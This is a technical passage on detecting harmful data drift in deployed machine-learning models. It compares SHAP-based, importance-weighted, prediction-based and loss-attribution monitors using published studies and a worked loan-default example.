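Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested whether a ranking of features by average SHAP value reveals a shift that harms a model. They trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets: a US survey of consumer spending, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, German credit applications, crime in US communities, and synthetic data. They then reran the models on test data with added noise. Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1, while uniform noise multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and moved it up or down by an amount chosen to make performance fall.

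The tests used two scores to compare the top features before and after. Overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Rank agreement is the share of positions that hold the same feature. If the top five change from A, B, C, D, E to A, B, C, E, F, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%, and the rank agreement is 60%.

On the synthetic data with Gaussian noise, the AUC of the random forest's predictions fell from 0.9471 to 0.8455. Yet its top five features stayed in the same order, and only one feature in the top ten changed. Amazon's ranking measure would probably also have stayed above 0.90, the level below which it triggers an alert. Noise in every feature can make a model's predictions worse without changing which features contribute most. Zafar and colleagues explain this differently, saying that such methods alter the data around one case and fit a simple model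 to the results. That describes LIME, whereas the version of SHAP they used computes attributions from the trees themselves.

An unchanged ranking was usually a good sign, though. The study reports 22 combinations of data, noise and model, including one natural shift, from the 2017–2019 consumer survey to the 2020 survey. These divide clearly into larger and smaller falls in AUC, measured in points of 0.01.

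| Fall in AUC | Results | Top-five SHAP ranking changed | Combined monitor raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 points | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Less than 1.5 points | 11 | 4 | 11 |

The ranking therefore missed two of the 11 larger falls: the synthetic case and a fall from 0.854 to 0.795 for boosted trees on the consumer survey. It also changed in four of the 11 cases where performance hardly fell. These counts are rough, partly because a few of the published scores can't be right. In one of the four cases, both lists contain the same five features and four of them keep their positions, so the fifth should have kept its position too.

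The table's last column shows FMMO, the combined monitor that the paper is named after. It raises an alert if any one of several signals changes: the SHAP ranking, the ranking from a small decision tree that imitates the model, a drift test on all the inputs together, or an estimate of performance from the model's confidence. It raised an alert in all 22 cases, even on the German credit data with Gaussian noise, where the random forest's AUC was 0.757 both before and after the noise was added. A monitor that always raised an alert would have had the same result, because Zafar and colleagues ran no test without drift. They acknowledge that their approach may increase false alarms.

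The imitating tree shows why such a test is needed. When Gaussian noise was added to the consumer survey, only two of the tree's top five features stayed in the top five, although the random forest's AUC fell by just 0.0001. The researchers trained a new tree on the noisy data, and small trees can differ a lot even between two samples from the same distribution.

The study also compared only rankings, not full distributions of attributions. In Mougan and colleagues' census experiment, a detector trained on full attribution vectors tracked a growing shift better than a ranking did. A detector of that kind might therefore have caught the two falls that the ranking missed.

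### More false positives, same top features

In another experiment, Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in the COMPAS data and measured the random forest's errors for a protected group and a privileged group. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model wrongly flags.

| | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, protected group | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
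| False positive rate, privileged group | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.93% | 63.06% | 59.78% |
| Accuracy, privileged group | 67.98% | 67.70% | 63.63% |

Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only that list would have had no warning about age. Zafar and colleagues call this a fairness blind spot.

But monitoring the predictions would probably have detected the strong noise. In the protected group, accuracy fell by about 4 points while the false positive rate rose by almost 33, so the model must also have flagged many more people correctly. If half of the group had a positive outcome, the share flagged rose from 52% to 80%, which gives a PSI of about 0.38. For the weak noise, the false positive rate rose by nearly 7 points, but the same calculation gives a PSI of 0.01, so monitoring the predictions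 would miss this milder harm at any usual threshold.

### When performance falls and the inputs don't move

Lafrance and colleagues simulated employees increasingly treating themselves instead of seeking professional help. Only the link between interference with work and treatment changed, so no monitor of the inputs could have detected the change. Precision settled below the floor of 0.70 once this link had weakened by about 35%. In 50 repeated simulations, this point was mostly between 21% and 44%. The model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.74 over the whole simulation.

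Besides the Jensen-Shannon scores, whose alarms were only sampling noise, the study used two other monitors on the inputs. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three features with the highest SHAP importance never gave a p-value below 0.24. The other monitor used principal component analysis to compress the data to five components, then measured the error in reconstructing the original data from them. This error stayed between 0.200 and 0.211, below its alarm level.

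Both of these monitors correctly raised no alarm, because the inputs had not drifted. For the same reason, monitoring the predictions or attributions wouldn't have revealed the failure, and detecting it would have required labels.

The same simulation also produced a false alarm that weighting would have reduced. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on age gave a p-value below 0.05 at eight of the 21 steps, counting the start. Lafrance and colleagues attribute such results to chance across 462 tests. But the p-value for age never exceeded 0.23, which suggests that the generated ages differed slightly from the reference sample throughout. Age was only about a ninth as important as the top feature, so a weighted monitor would have ranked it low.

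The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) had a similar failure in practice. It uses a logistic regression to estimate each veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated these scores for more than 5 million veterans a year. Of the tenth of veterans with the highest scores in December 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died, compared with 14.3% for December 2020.

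The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, but the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In 2020 the model therefore predicted about 40,000 more events than occurred. Monitoring the average prediction would have missed this change. Counting the veterans flagged as high risk wouldn't have helped either, because this group is always a tenth of the total.

To find the cause, Kolla and colleagues used a form of importance-weighted drift, plotting each input's drift against its odds ratio, which measures how strongly the model responds to that input. They found pronounced shifts in 19 inputs, including hospital stays, office visits and blood pressure. But when they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they had identified, its performance deteriorated just as much.

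The fall in the outcome rate explains most of the deterioration. If the model had flagged the same share of veterans with an event, and the same share without one, as in 2016, the lower rate alone would have reduced the figure from 18.3% to about 14.9%. The timing also suggests that input shifts were not the main cause, because the figure had already fallen to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores and most of the shifts occurred during 2020. An input monitor would have given its clearest warning a year after the largest fall.

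### Harmless and harmful changes in X-rays

It is easy to cause a false alarm deliberately by changing features that a model doesn't use. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) did this with two networks that read chest X-rays, changing the images' representations only in directions that the output layer ignores. All 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, so performance couldn't change. A test on the representation's first 64 principal components still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the logits for the five diseases in the study raised none.

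They then distorted the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them. Across both networks, the representation test detected 58 of 60 changes and the logit test detected 31. On undistorted images, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 checks of each network, so oversensitivity doesn't explain the difference.

To find out which alarms indicated harm, Badea and colleagues measured harm as a rise in the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) and as a loss of AUC. For each drift measure, they fitted formulas that predicted each kind of harm from the size of the drift, using nine kinds of distortion on one network. They then tested the formulas on a tenth kind with the other network. The table divides each formula's error by the error from always predicting the average harm, so a figure below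 1 means that the drift measure helped predict harm.

| Drift measure | Error in predicting Brier harm | Error in predicting AUC loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Average shift in logits | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Average shift in principal components | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The shift in probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score and the worst predictor of a lower AUC. Part of the reason is that adding the same amount to every patient's logit changes all the probabilities but not the patients' order, so the Brier score can get worse while the AUC stays the same.

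The distortions were simulated, and neither network reached the AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance. They repeated the experiment with two networks that did, and again only the representation test reacted to changes in the ignored directions. The AUC comparison was exploratory, so the reversal in the table is less certain than the result for the ignored directions.

An earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), compared three drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. One used the images, one used the classifier's 14 outputs, and one combined them. The combined one detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed about the same. Because that detector used both images and outputs, its result doesn't show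 whether the classifier's predictions had changed.

It's also possible that the alarm was correct. When Kore and colleagues added patients from one hospital site to the live sample, the average performance scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases changed more. The labels came from software that processed the radiologists' reports, and a pandemic might change how radiologists describe a lung.

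The detectors could also miss large changes in the patient population. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector detected a shift when the researchers replaced 5% of the live sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it did so only when they replaced 30%. With 500 images, it didn't detect an increase in men even when they replaced half of the sample. Adding the images helped little, since the output detector alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. AUC barely changed in most of these tests, so detecting more of the shifts would have produced more alarms when AUC hadn't fallen.

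### Hospital records over time

Attributions can change before performance visibly falls. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained boosted trees to predict which emergency patients at a hospital in Southampton, England, would need admission. They converted each patient's absolute SHAP values into shares of their total and tracked the weekly averages. Around the start of the pandemic in March 2020, the shares for respiration rate and mode of arrival rose. Fewer patients were walking in, and those who came by ambulance were more likely to need admission. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it, but the drop was not statistically clear in the first few weeks.

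An alarm in March would therefore have given some warning. But the share for respiration rate had also peaked in December 2019, possibly because of flu, while the model's performance was stable. Duckworth and colleagues didn't set an alarm level, so their study can't show how many false alarms there would have been. Meta's continuous attribution alerts had low precision for a similar reason, as changes in users' behaviour looked like faults.

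Whether an alarm is false can also depend on what a hospital uses the model for. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained boosted trees on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital near Perth, Australia, and tested the model on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The patient's main complaint was the third most important feature, and its PSI exceeded 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. A monitor would have raised an alarm almost continuously, whether it was unweighted or gave priority to important features.

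For ranking patients, nearly all of those alarms would have been false. The model's AUC averaged 0.875 over the six years, compared with 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data. The hospital could also add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many beds it would need, but the error in that estimate rose from 0.04 beds a day to an average of 7.42. Retraining every three or six months reduced it to between 4 and 4.5. Even for bed planning, staff couldn't have told from an alarm that was nearly always on when the problem became serious. The PSI was already high in 2018, but Williams and colleagues found that most of the deterioration occurred between 2020 and 2022.

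A monitor of the predictions can be more selective. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested for drift in the outputs of a model that predicts deaths among patients in seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, the monitor detected no shift. It did detect changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. These shifts came with worse performance in several patient groups, including a 0.12 drop in AUC for patients with respiratory disease.

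The result supports monitoring outputs, but Subasri and colleagues don't report the model's performance after the troponin change, so the lack of an alarm may have been either correct or a miss. They also found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but did find shifts in April 2020 when they used 14-day windows.

*A global log for medical AI* describes a similar uncertainty at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation.

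Clalit uses a model with 48 features to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitor detected a real drift in one feature, which could have affected the risk score if the feature had been more important. An importance-weighted monitor would have given this drift low priority. That would have been right if the feature was also a weak predictor of hospital admission, but the paper doesn't compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

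The table sets out what each study reports about the inputs, the model and its performance.

| Study and shift | Did the inputs change? | Did the model's behaviour change? | Did performance fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues, synthetic data, Gaussian noise, random forest | Yes | Top five attributions kept their order; predictions not reported | Yes, AUC fell by 10 points |
| Zafar and colleagues, COMPAS, strong noise | Yes, age and race | Yes, the model flagged more people; age stayed outside the top five | Yes, false positives rose in both groups |
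| Lafrance and colleagues, weaker link to treatment | No | No | Yes, precision fell below 0.70 |
| Kolla and colleagues, veterans, 2016 to 2020 | Yes, mostly in 2020 | Average prediction unchanged | Yes, fewer high-risk veterans had an event |
| Badea and colleagues, ignored directions | Only the internal representation | No | No |
| Badea and colleagues, distorted X-rays | Yes | Logit test detected 31 of 60 changes | Depended on the distortion and the measure |
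| Kore and colleagues, COVID-19 | Yes | Not reported separately | Average AUC stable |
| Duckworth and colleagues, COVID-19 | Yes | Yes, attributions changed | Yes, slightly, but not clearly in the first weeks |
| Williams and colleagues, 2018 to 2023 | Yes | Not reported separately | AUC held up; bed estimates got worse |
| Subasri and colleagues, BNP and D-dimer | Yes | Yes, outputs shifted | Yes, in several patient groups |
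| Subasri and colleagues, troponin | Yes, new blood test | No shift detected | Not reported |
| Clalit, in *A global log for medical AI* | Yes, one feature | Apparently not | Not reported |

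## Which kind of relevance should set the weights, and what should cover the rest?

Most of the measures so far weight drift by how much a feature matters to the model's predictions. A feature can also matter to the outcome or to the model's errors. To see the difference, suppose the model in the earlier example predicts loan defaults. It kept predicting a risk of 0.26 while the true risk rose to 0.56.

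The bank records whether an applicant has missed a payment (U) and whether the applicant has lost a job (V), but the model uses U and ignores V. Half the reference applicants have missed a payment. Of these, the 10% who have lost a job have a default risk of 80% and the rest have a risk of 20%, so the model predicts 26% for the whole group. In the other half, nobody has lost a job, and the model correctly predicts a risk of 6%. The average prediction and the default rate are both 16%.

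The table shows three possible weights for each feature, in percentage points.

| What the feature matters to | Measure, averaged over reference applicants | Missed payment | Lost job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Absolute SHAP value | 10 | 0 |
| Outcome | Gap between the default rate of applicants with the same value and the overall rate | 10 | 6.4 |
| Errors | Gap between the default rate of applicants with the same value and their average prediction | 0 | 5.4 |

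Missed payments get no weight when weights are based on the model's errors, because the model is right on average both for applicants with a missed payment and for those without. If missed payments become more common, predictions and defaults rise together. Among applicants who have lost a job, the default rate is 54 percentage points higher than the model predicts, so the model will do worse if job losses become more common.

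Relevance to the model's errors is the best basis for weights meant to find harmful shifts. Calculating these weights requires outcomes, which reference data usually include. Tools more often use relevance to the predictions, which depends on the choice of model. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* points out that a model unable to represent a complicated relationship will rank a feature as unimportant even if it strongly affects the outcome.

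### Crediting a feature the model ignores

Some attribution methods give credit to a feature the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two ways of filling in absent features described earlier. They call Shapley values interventional if the filled-in values come from the whole reference sample, and observational if they come only from matching cases.

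With interventional values, losing a job has an attribution of zero. With observational values, fixing only the job loss raises the expected prediction from 16% to 26%, because every reference applicant who lost a job had also missed a payment. Fixing it after the missed payment adds nothing, so the attribution for an applicant who has lost a job is the average of 10 and 0, or 5 points. The average absolute attribution over the whole reference sample is 0.5 points. It rises to 1.7 points if job losses among applicants with a missed payment rise from 10% to 60%, provided that the team still draws absent features from the reference data. A monitor of observational attributions could therefore detect this shift.

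But the credit depends on the correlation between job loss and missed payments. The credit would disappear if 10% of applicants without a missed payment had also lost a job. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that observational values still describe how the model behaves, while accounting for the correlations in the data.

They also can't help with a feature that never varied in training, such as x₂ in the XOR example. Knowing that x₂ is 0 doesn't change the expected prediction, because x₂ is 0 in every reference case. When x₂ becomes 1, there are no matching reference cases to draw from.

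Observational values divide credit among correlated features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5, the observational values become 1, 2.25 and 2.75, and as the correlation approaches 1, the values for x₂ and x₃ each approach 2.5. The interventional values stay at 1, 2 and 3.

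*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that interventional values are the right choice because an explanation should describe how changing the model's inputs affects its output. In the paper's example, a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, which is always an exact copy of x₁. The observational method gives x₂ half the credit, although changing x₂ would not affect the output.

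Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values. They also fitted a lasso model to a simulated cancer drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

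For monitoring, this supports using interventional values to explain why predictions have moved. The gene experiment shows that observational values can reveal informative features that the model ignores, but it did not involve drift. It also suggests a faster solution, which is to use interventional values with an elastic net, a relative of the lasso that tends to keep groups of correlated features. This found about as many of the true genes, and the elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the observational values took six hours on a laptop. In the earlier example of stated and verified income, an elastic net might have kept both, which would have given drift in verified income some weight.

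### Weights based on the outcome

A monitor can also weight each feature by how well it predicts the outcome, regardless of the model. On its chart of drift against importance, DataRobot uses permutation importance for its own models and for custom ones, but an ACE (alternating conditional expectations) score for external models. According to DataRobot's *Features and data*, the score measures how strongly a single feature correlates with the target, including in non-linear ways. For example, it can detect that both high and low incomes go with a high risk, even if the ordinary correlation is zero.

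For yes-or-no features and outcomes, the ordinary correlation is enough. In the loan example it is 0.40 for job loss and 0.27 for missed payments. The order differs from the table above because a correlation gives more weight to rare features with large effects. If the chart used these scores, drift in job loss could fall in the red quadrant instead of the yellow one, but the horizontal axis would no longer show what the model uses. DataRobot's *Feature Impact* distinguishes the two kinds of score, and anyone comparing two models' charts needs to know which kind each chart shows.

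The score also misses interactions. Even if x₂ in the XOR example had varied evenly in training, half the outcomes would have been 1 for each value of x₂, so its score would have been zero.

Users of DataRobot's own models can also see ACE scores in the list from which they pick features to track, so a user could find job loss there and add it. If the feature has no permutation importance, the drift chart shows its importance as "N/A".

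Training a second model can capture interactions. Evidently's *Feature importance in data drift*, which documents older versions of the software, describes a function that trains a random forest on the user's data and reports the forest's importances. The function needs a column of outcomes, and it trains separate forests on the reference and live data if the user supplies both. Evidently recommends supplying importances from the deployed model's training instead. The weights would then describe the deployed model, and a feature it ignores would again get a weight of zero.

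A drawback of weights based on the outcome is that they give high priority to drift in missed payments, which the model handles correctly, and in any feature that only repeats information the model already has.

### Which feature causes the errors?

Once outcomes arrive, a team can divide the model's error among the features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) does this by computing Shapley values for the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, instead of for the prediction. A negative value means that using the feature reduces the error, and a positive value means that using it increases the error.

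They tested this on 147,000 hospital procedures, with a model that predicts how long each one will take. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap did not visibly change the overall error, because few procedures took place in those rooms, but the loss attribution for room 6 clearly changed from negative to positive.

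The method also revealed two unplanned problems. A fault in the records system had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. A procedure for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had also become faster because of new catheters and staffing changes, so the feature that identified the procedure eventually made predictions worse. This second problem is a concept shift, which attributions of the predictions can't detect.

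Loss attributions work well here because the hospital knows the duration as soon as the procedure ends, but they can't identify an ignored feature as the cause. When job losses rise in the loan example, the average squared error for applicants with a missed payment increases from 0.19 to 0.34. The loss attribution for job loss stays at zero because changing that feature never changes the prediction. The attribution for missed payments goes from −0.02 to −0.08, so the feature appears more helpful. This is because the model predicts a risk of 26% with a missed payment and 6% without one, and 26% is closer to the new risk of 56%. A team that looked only for features with positive attributions would find nothing wrong.

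*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares how much each feature reduces the error in old and new labelled data, and raises an alarm if the reduction has changed. The test could detect the failure in the loan example, but it would point to missed payments. To find the real cause, the team would have to compare the model's errors for applicants who have and haven't lost a job.

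### Estimating the damage without labels

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, try to attribute a loss of performance before any new labels arrive. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), works as follows:

1. It matches live cases with reference cases so that the total squared distance between the pairs is as small as possible.
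2. It gives each live case the known label of its reference partner.
3. It resets some of the live case's features to the partner's values, runs the model and measures the loss against the borrowed label.
4. It repeats this for different sets of features and uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in loss among them.

Shanbhag and colleagues also swap values between paired rows, but they measure how much the predictions change, while XPE estimates whether the change makes the predictions worse.

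XPE assumes that the shift changes the inputs but hardly affects the labels. Dirt on a camera lens fits this assumption, because a picture of a 4 still shows a 4. Let ε be the largest change in the probability of any outcome when a case moves from its old inputs to its new ones. If the loss is always between 0 and 1 and the matching recovers the real transformation, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one.

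The rise in job losses violates this assumption. Losing a job raises an applicant's risk from 20% to 80%, so ε is 0.6 and the estimate could be off by 1.2, more than the largest possible loss. When each reference case's label goes to exactly one live case, as typically happened in the experiments, the estimated default rate can't change. XPE would also give job loss an attribution of zero. This would be correct if a fault in the records had caused the apparent rise.

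Decker and colleagues object to simply combining drift with importance, because a model may cope well with drift in an important feature. They also warn that attributions can become unreliable on shifted data. To test the combination, they kept each case's attributions only for features that had drifted according to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They tested two other measures as well: the change in attributions between matched cases, and a variant of XPE that uses the model's uncertainty instead of borrowed labels.

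The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with the actual change in loss. The correlations for images are averages over eight kinds of corruption, such as fog and spatter. The last column covers four tabular datasets with two models each, where 25% of the values in one column of the data were missing.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Chest X-rays | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
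| XPE | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| XPE with uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Change in attributions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Attributions of drifted features | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

XPE was clearly better on images, where the corruptions left the true labels unchanged and the borrowed labels were right more than 85% of the time. On tabular data, the kind a bank would use, its correlation was 0.12 or less in seven of eight tests. The combination of drift and attribution did badly everywhere, which supports the objection. But the evaluation scored individual cases, while commercial tools multiply or filter by an average importance over the whole dataset, so the results don't show how well those tools rank features.

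In another experiment, Decker and colleagues trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices, then tested it on different mixtures of men and women. As the share of women rose, XPE and its variant attributed more of the drop in performance to the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices, but the other two methods didn't.

### Four ways to cover ignored features

Decker and colleagues note that nobody can estimate performance without labels under arbitrary shifts, but a team can choose which failures to guard against. The table shows how four checks would respond to changes in the loan example. It assumes that each sample includes 1,000 applicants with a missed payment, and that outcomes are known for 100 of those in the live sample.

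| Change | Harmful? | PSI of each ignored feature above 0.25 | Ignored features given the used ones | Second model with all features | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses rise from 10% to 60% | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Job losses rise from 10% to 20% | Yes | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Probably no alarm |
| A fault raises recorded job losses to 60% | No | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
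| An ignored feature unrelated to defaults drifts a lot | No | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A column that never varied starts to vary and raises the risk | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the rise is large |
| The risk rises but no recorded feature changes | Yes | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the rise is large |

The simplest check is an unweighted alarm for large drift in ignored features. If job losses rise from 10% to 60% of applicants with a missed payment, they rise from 5% to 30% of all applicants, which gives a PSI of 0.52. A rise from 10% to 20% of applicants with a missed payment gives a PSI of only 0.04, although it adds 60 defaults per 1,000 of those applicants. With samples this large, chance will rarely push a PSI above 0.25, so the main drawback is having to investigate real drift that doesn't matter. DataRobot's quadrants would class job loss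 as a less urgent feature, but users can star it so that the tool treats it as important.

Testing the ignored features given the used ones is more precise because it checks for changes in P(V | U), the mix that determines the risk in the earlier formula. In the loan example, the team only has to compare job losses among applicants with a missed payment. This test could also detect the joint change described earlier, which leaves both PSIs at zero.

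When the model uses many features, few applicants will have identical values for all of them. The team could then train one detector to distinguish reference cases from live ones using only the used features, and another using all the features. If the detector with all the features does better, the ignored features have changed in a way that the used ones don't explain. In the loan example, the best possible AUC is 0.50 with only the used features and 0.69 with all of them. This method takes more data and computation, and neither detector shows whether the change affects defaults. Panda and colleagues say that tests of the inputs, including conditional ones, often raise false alarms for this reason.

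A second model trained on all features can estimate the effect on defaults. On the reference data, it and the deployed model both predict an average risk of 26% for applicants with a missed payment. After job losses rise to 60%, the second model predicts 56%, and the 30-point gap between the two is the deployed model's error. For a single ignored feature, the bank can get the same result with characteristic analysis, replacing the points for each bin with the average error in that bin:

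change in error = sum over bins of (live share − reference share) × (default rate − prediction, on reference data).

Among applicants with a missed payment, this is 0.5 × 54 + (−0.5) × (−6) = 30 points.

This check comes closest to weighting drift by its relevance to the errors. It requires enough reference cases with each value, and it assumes that the risk for each kind of applicant stays the same. The bank also has to maintain a second model, which may drop the same features as the deployed one if it is a lasso. If the second model is better, the bank should often deploy it instead. But the bank may have left a feature out of the deployed model for legal or cost reasons, which may also rule out using that feature for monitoring.

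Comparing predictions with known outcomes is the only one of the four checks that measures harm directly. If the risk is 56%, about 56 of the 100 applicants will default instead of the predicted 26, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. A bank would need about 435 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 26% to 32%. A hospital can pay a radiologist to label X-rays this week, but a bank has to wait to see whether borrowers default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

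If a team raised an alert whenever any one check did, it would risk the same problem as FMMO's combined monitor, which raised an alert in every case. It would do better to use the checks that need no labels to choose which cases to label. If job losses have risen, ten outcomes from applicants who have lost a job and missed a payment may be enough to show that the model is wrong, because it predicts between two and three defaults among them and about eight would occur.
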